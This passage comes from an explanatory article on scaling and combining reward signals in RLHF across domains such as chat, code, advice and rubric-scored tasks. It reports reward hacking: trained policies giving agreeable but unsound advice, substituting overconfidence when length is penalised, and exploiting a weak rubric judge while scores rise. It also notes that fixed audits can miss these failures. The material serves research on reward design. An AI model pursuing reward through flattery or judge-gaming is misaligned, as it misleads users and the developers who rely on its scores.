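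Yu and colleagues then multiply each question's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards relative to the batch average, within limits. This restores some of the information about spread that the first division removed. Finally, they subtract each dataset's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 0.481, up from 0.414 with an earlier method, but the comparison covers the whole system, including the new reward components, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset scaling.

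In all three studies, the rewards come mainly from task metrics, with an LLM judge for some of the medical captions. None tests whether domain scaling improves RLHF with a single preference-trained reward model.

### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) removes the scale entirely. For each prompt, the method samples 100 responses from the reference policy and scores them. A response's new reward is the share of those 100 that it outscores, with ties counting as half. A chat reply that scores 4 and a code fix that scores −3 both get a new reward of 0.8 if each outscores 80 of the reference responses to its own prompt.

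This reward depends only on the order of the scores, so offsets and slopes do not affect it. Curved scales do not affect it either, for example when a reward model compresses differences among good responses. GRPO's linear normalisation would not remove such a curve.

The ranks of the reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, provided that ties are negligible. The RLHF optimum then has the same shape everywhere. With β at 0.5, the new policy's average rank is

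1 / (1 − exp(−2)) − 0.5 = 0.66,

so by the reward model's ranking it beats a reference response 66% of the time in every domain. Its KL from the reference is about 0.15 in every domain too. One β now has the same effect on chat and code, which is what a developer might have expected from the start.

However, responses with equal ranks can differ in quality. Suppose the reference policy writes uniformly good chat replies but code that usually fails. A chat reply and a code fix at the 95th percentile both earn 0.95, but the chat reply may be barely better than the median reply, while the code fix works and the median fix does not. A fix that is far better than all 100 reference responses also earns the same score, 1, as one that is slightly better than all of them. Ranks make the policy's standing relative to the reference comparable across domains, which is a weaker property than measuring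 quality with the same slope and offset in every domain.

Using 100 responses also leaves some error. Under Balashankar and colleagues' bound, all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones with 95% probability. The extra sampling happens before training, so it doesn't slow the reinforcement learning.

To show that the scale varies between prompts, the researchers took 10 random prompts from a helpfulness dataset, scored 100 reference responses to each and plotted the scores against their ranks. Most of the plots were clearly not straight lines, and how far they departed from one varied with the prompt. This is evidence that score distributions differ between prompts within one domain. The cause could be the reward model's scale, or the responses to some prompts could really have varied more in quality than the responses to others.

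Using ranks in training gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than several other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar trade-off on summaries. The results were similar to those of GRPO, which needs several fresh responses per prompt during training.

Balashankar and colleagues got their largest gains by also transforming the ranks. Developers sometimes sample several responses from the finished policy and show the user only the best, so the transformation emphasised the top of the scale. With the best of four responses, this raised win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, compared with the best alternative method. For harmlessness, they emphasised the bottom of the scale to protect against attackers who keep sampling until they get a harmful response. This raised win rates for the worst of several responses by up to 5%.

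A larger reward model judged these comparisons and agreed with human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, so the win rates only approximate what people would prefer. More importantly for comparisons across tasks, each objective had its own reward model, so the results show that ranks work well within a domain, but not whether they help a policy trained on several domains at once.

### Penalising information about the domain

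The methods so far adjust scores after the reward model has produced them. Developers can instead train the reward model so that its scores don't reveal the category of the prompt or response. *Idea*, which proposes fairness constraints for reward models, does this by minimising the mutual information between scores and sensitive categories. Mutual information measures how much knowing the score helps you guess the category, and it is zero only if the scores have the same distribution in every category.

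The method uses adversarial training, in which one network typically learns to identify the category while the reward model learns to make this harder. The paper reports nearly neutral scores on two tests of social stereotypes and improved fairness across 19 categories of harm in a safety dataset.

For stereotypes, it may be right to require equal score distributions, because two sentences that differ only in the group they mention should score the same. Across task domains, the same requirement would also erase impact, the real differences in quality between domains. Meredith's definition requires scores to be independent of the domain only at a given level of quality, while the penalty requires independence overall, which is right only when quality has the same distribution in every domain.

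The penalty is also poorly suited to ordinary RLHF. If it only shifted each domain's offset, the shift would cancel and the optimal policy would stay the same. It can change that policy only by altering the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, including gaps that reflect real differences in quality. The penalty would be better suited to scores meant for a single global threshold, where offsets matter, but erasing a real difference in quality also does the most harm there.

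Ouyang and colleagues use a different penalty, on the gap between the preferred and rejected response in each pair. One version adds a term proportional to

(sum of the gaps)² / (sum of the squared gaps),

which is largest when all the gaps are equal. For gaps of 1 and 3 it is 1.6, and for gaps of 2 and 2 it is 2. They report that the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness data became more alike, with almost no change in accuracy.

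This result is surprising because offsets cancel in every gap, so the penalty does not directly push the reward model to align them. The alignment may be a side effect of changes elsewhere in the shared network. The penalty also does not restore slope invariance. The reward gap should be smaller when one response is slightly better than the other than when it is far better, and equal gaps would remove that distinction. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the same penalty directly to policy training, performance rose and then fell as the penalty's weight increased. They attribute the fall to too much emphasis on fairness at the expense of utility.

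*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains the reward model's accuracy instead of its scores. It requires the model to be equally likely to rank a pair correctly for each demographic group, either overall or among cases that share some other characteristic. If the groups were task domains, the overall version would force equal accuracy even if one domain's pairs were harder to rank. The conditional version could compare pairs with similar gaps in quality, which is fairer, but equal accuracy would still not show that the domains have equal offsets or slopes.

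A penalty closer to Meredith's definition would remove only the domain information that remains in the scores after matching on quality. It would preserve impact and could correct both offsets and slopes. To train with it, developers would need quality ratings that mean the same thing in chat and in code.

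## Differences of construct in RLHF training

When a reward model's score reflects the wrong quality in some domain, the worse of two responses to a prompt can score higher, and rescaling cannot correct that order.

Suppose a reward model tracks correctness in code but agreeable tone in advice. A user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One response warns about the risk (quality 3, tone 1) and the other encourages them (quality 1, tone 3). The reference policy gives each response half the time, so its average quality is 2. The table shows the policy after RLHF with β = 0.5.

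| Rule for advice scores | Lead of the cheerful response | Probability of the cheerful response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × tone | 2 | 98% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 × tone | 1 | 88% | 1.24 |
| 0.1 × tone | 0.2 | 60% | 1.80 |

A flatter slope reduces the harm, but any positive slope still makes the advice worse than it was before training. Converting rewards to ranks, or normalising them as GRPO does, keeps the responses in the same order, so the cheerful response still scores higher. The average reward rises in both domains, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

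### When one correction creates another fault

A developer can try to fix a reward model by subtracting an unwanted feature's contribution from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that the policy may then gain reward through another unwanted feature, because reward models rely on several at once.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions without listed options. For the trivia questions, the policies also stated how confident they were. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy.

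| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have considered it a success. Calibration error was 0.26 before training and 0.25 after training without a penalty, so ordinary RLHF did not cause the increase in calibration error seen with the penalty.

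The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it shifted the policy towards confident answers. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them came from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because reward models often penalise hedging and cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. But they did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence more strongly in the trained policy's responses, and the penalty may have damaged factual recall in some other way.

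Correcting for length can also create a difference between domains. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve to scores and lengths across all prompts, then subtracts it. On general requests, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlation among responses to the same prompt, the relevant measure when a developer picks the best response.

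| Reward model | General requests: before, after | Mathematics: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06, −0.10 | 0.03, 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13, −0.07 | 0.02, 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07, −0.14 | −0.01, 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09, −0.23 | −0.02, 0.07 |

After the correction, the four newer reward models favour shorter answers to general requests and longer solutions in mathematics. Differences between prompts could explain this. If hard problems have long solutions with low scores, the fitted curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it adds a reward for length. The correction's practical effects were mostly small, but it lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% when AllenAI-Llama-8B was used to pick the best of 64 mathematical solutions.

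### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. An early version of *Reward Bias Substitution* reported that sycophantic responses were longer or shorter than others depending on the evaluation data. Eight language models answered people who had asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly. Sycophantic responses were 24 characters longer under what the paper called human labels and 128 characters longer under an LLM judge's labels, but 43 characters shorter where the two sets of labels disagreed.

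The revised version does not support this reversal. It covers 14,375 responses about posters whom forum users had judged to be at fault. Responses that the LLM judge labelled as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter. The other label, which turns out to be the language model's own verdict in a separate query, had no reliable relation to length. The revision also reports inferring from the data which value of the judge's label meant endorsement, so the sign may have changed between versions because the label was read differently.

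A length penalty could favour responses that endorse the user's view if those responses are shorter. In the training run, however, the penalty did not significantly affect how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

A simulation better supports the idea that a correction can depend on the data used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that curves with the unwanted feature, so its slope differs between low and high values of that feature. Shifting the feature's average in the evaluation data changed its estimated effect from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on the first estimate lowered true reward, while the one based on the second raised it.

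### Why a fixed test set can miss the failure

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses, which they call an audit distribution, cannot always separate a successful correction from a substituted one. In their construction, each response has three features. Length and confidence can stand for the two unwanted ones, and the third is quality. The correction removes length from the reward:

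before: length + confidence + quality

after: confidence + quality.

The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set but may be correlated in the responses of the reference policy. With normally distributed features of variance 1, RLHF moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes another feature's average by

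−(correlation of that feature with length) / β.

The table uses four reference policies, with β at 0.5.

| Correlation of length with confidence, quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| −0.5, −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5, 0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0, 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

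The audit responses, their scores before and after the correction, and their true quality are identical in all four rows. Any statistic computed from them is therefore identical too, whether it is pairwise accuracy, calibration or a correlation with quality. (The published proof uses positive correlations between length and the second feature, so that feature falls. Its definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, and the negative correlations here match the rise in confidence in the training run.)

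The proof shows that an audit can fail, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance when picking the best of many responses, and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a fixed set was informative but far from decisive.

The result also depends on the audit responses differing from those of the reference policy. If a developer samples the audit set from that policy and knows the quality of each response, they can estimate what RLHF will produce by weighting the responses by exp(score / β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

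### Testing invariance before and after training

An invariance test is also a statistic computed on a fixed set of responses. For the reward model that tracks correctness in code and tone in advice, suppose that before training, the soundest advice is also the most agreeable.

| | Code: quality, score | Advice: quality, tone, score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker response before training | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
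| Better response before training | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Typical response after training | 5, 5 | 2, 5, 5 |

Before training, the reward model's offset and slope are the same for advice and code, and comparing responses of equal quality reveals no differential item functioning (DIF). During training, the policy learns to give advice that is agreeable but unsound. This advice has a quality of 2 but scores 5, while a code fix of the same quality would score 2. The reward model has not changed, but Meredith's definition of measurement invariance refers to a population of responses, and training has replaced the population on which the reward model passed the DIF test.

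Investigators need to test invariance again on the responses that training produces. A simpler approximation is to sample many responses from the reference policy and test the highest-scoring ones. Both tests require new human ratings or outcome measures. A factor model of several reward models would not be enough, because it would not detect a preference for tone that they all share.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies from different lineages and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as true quality. They also prove that this information is enough to classify a correction, but only with respect to the unwanted features the investigator has listed. Testing invariance is also difficult because trained responses may cluster near the top of the scale, leaving little variation from which to estimate a slope. Including responses from earlier stages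 of training would help.

### Separate reward models

Developers can train a separate reward model for each construct, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety in its 2023 Llama 2 chat models. Each score then has a clearer meaning, but RLHF still needs one number per response, so the difficulty is then in combining the scores.

Suppose a developer uses the safety score as the reward when it is below 0 and the helpfulness score otherwise. A slightly unsafe reply with a safety score of −0.5 gets a reward of −0.5. A safe but unhelpful reply with a helpfulness score of −3 gets a reward of −3, so training favours the unsafe reply. The offset no longer cancels because different reward models scored the two replies to the same prompt.

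*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) chooses the reward by prompt. It scores free-form answers in mathematics, logic and science with a reward model that predicts whether they match a reference solution, search tasks with a Bradley–Terry model, and code with test cases. Offsets between domains then cancel within each prompt, but the slopes can still differ, since a predicted probability cannot exceed 1 and a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed limit.

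### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can make correctness the construct by rewarding it directly instead of inferring it from preferences, but only on tasks where a program can verify the answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* found that simple rules could check 60.3% of its mathematics questions and 45.4% of its multi-subject questions. When given an expert's reference answer, two language models agreed closely on whether responses were correct (kappa above 0.86), so model-based checking can extend the method to questions that simple rules cannot check.

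The check also has to measure the right thing. When Su and colleagues rewarded responses that contained the reference answer, accuracy in mathematics rose from 43.4% to 57.2%, but it fell to 41.7% when they rewarded word overlap with the reference answer instead.

Even checkable rewards need a common unit to be comparable across tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) trains one agent on several kinds of task. On an office task, the agent gets a reward of 0.6 for completing 60% of the work and the full reward of 1 once its score reaches 0.70. On a software repair, the agent gets 1 if the repair passes every required test and 0 otherwise, even if it passes 60% of them.

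*T1* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer terminal, tries to score tasks on one scale. Under a simple pass ratio, passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task and 2 of 4 on an easy one would both score 0.5. *T1* instead divides the number of passed checks by 20 for every task, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.1. It gives harder tasks more checks, and each check is meant to represent a similar amount of work. The common scale depends on that assumption, which would be harder to defend when comparing code with advice than when comparing two terminal tasks.

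### Rubrics and item response theory

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly write a rubric for each prompt, and an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. The rubric states what the score is supposed to measure. For the restaurant question, it might require the response to mention the risk of losing the money. But each prompt then has its own instrument, with different criteria and difficulty.

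Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply a model from educational testing to this problem. Instead of adding up points, they estimate the quality z that best explains which criteria a response meets. The probability of meeting criterion j is

Φ(a_j × (z − b_j)),

where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. A network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The method combines the verdicts with a normal prior for z, centred on zero, and uses the most probable value of z as the reward.

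Suppose a rubric has criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior variance is 1. One response meets the two easier criteria and another meets the two harder ones. Equal points would give both responses 2/3, but the model gives the first 0.34 and the second 0.25. The second scores lower because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence against a response that otherwise looks good. The model therefore breaks the tie, although GRPO's normalisation can exaggerate the small gap.

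Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on two sets of science prompts, one set of medical prompts and a general rubric benchmark. With their method, the policy met 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 73.4% after GRPO with ordinary rubric points. With two other policies, the results were within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could be partly due to chance. The method can also reduce judging by selecting only the most informative half of the criteria, and the average then stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

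The model assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one quality, and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. The estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and the rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. A rubric with two criteria for the same thing may therefore count it twice.

The method can also change the construct. Suppose a medical rubric gives ten points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, but meeting that criterion has little relation to meeting the others. The criterion will have low discrimination and barely affect the reward, even though the rubric's author considered it the most important. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the share of available points earned rose along with the share of criteria met, so this does not seem to have been a serious problem on average.

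Yazdani and colleagues define quality separately for each rubric, so a z of 1 on a medical prompt need not represent the same quality as a z of 1 on a science prompt. A developer could link the rubrics by adding a few shared criteria, such as "makes no false statements", and testing whether these criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination in each domain. At least one shared criterion would have to serve as an anchor.

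Rubrics can also fail under optimisation. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a weak LLM judge applied the rubrics during GRPO. The share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained policy higher than the initial policy on completeness but lower on factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run, but a test conducted only before training would miss this pattern.

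### How current training combines these methods

Recent systems choose the reward to suit the task. *ZGCM-1* (2026) rewards correct answers in mathematics, the fraction of tests passed in code, and correctness or instruction following elsewhere. Others combine scoring methods within a single prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) sends each criterion in a rubric either to a deterministic check or to an LLM judge. This raised the average score across 15 vision-language benchmarks by 4.7 points over the base model and did better than checkable rewards alone.

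*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, goes further and drops scalar reward models. DeepSeek trains a specialist model for each domain with its own prompts and rewards. Rules and test cases score work that is easy to verify, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics scores the rest. DeepSeek then uses distillation to train one model to imitate the specialists, replacing the mixed-task reinforcement learning it used for an earlier model.

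Training separate specialists largely avoids comparing a code reward with a chat reward, since each specialist can train on its own reward scale. Developers still have to decide how much of each specialist's behaviour the final model should learn, and the final model will pick up faults from any specialist trained on the wrong construct.

DeepSeek also uses the policy itself as the generative reward model, training it to write and judge responses at the same time. The reward model therefore changes during training, so the same response could score differently at the end than at the beginning. Developers could check for this by having each version of the model score the same human-rated responses from every domain, along with newly rated responses from the current policy.
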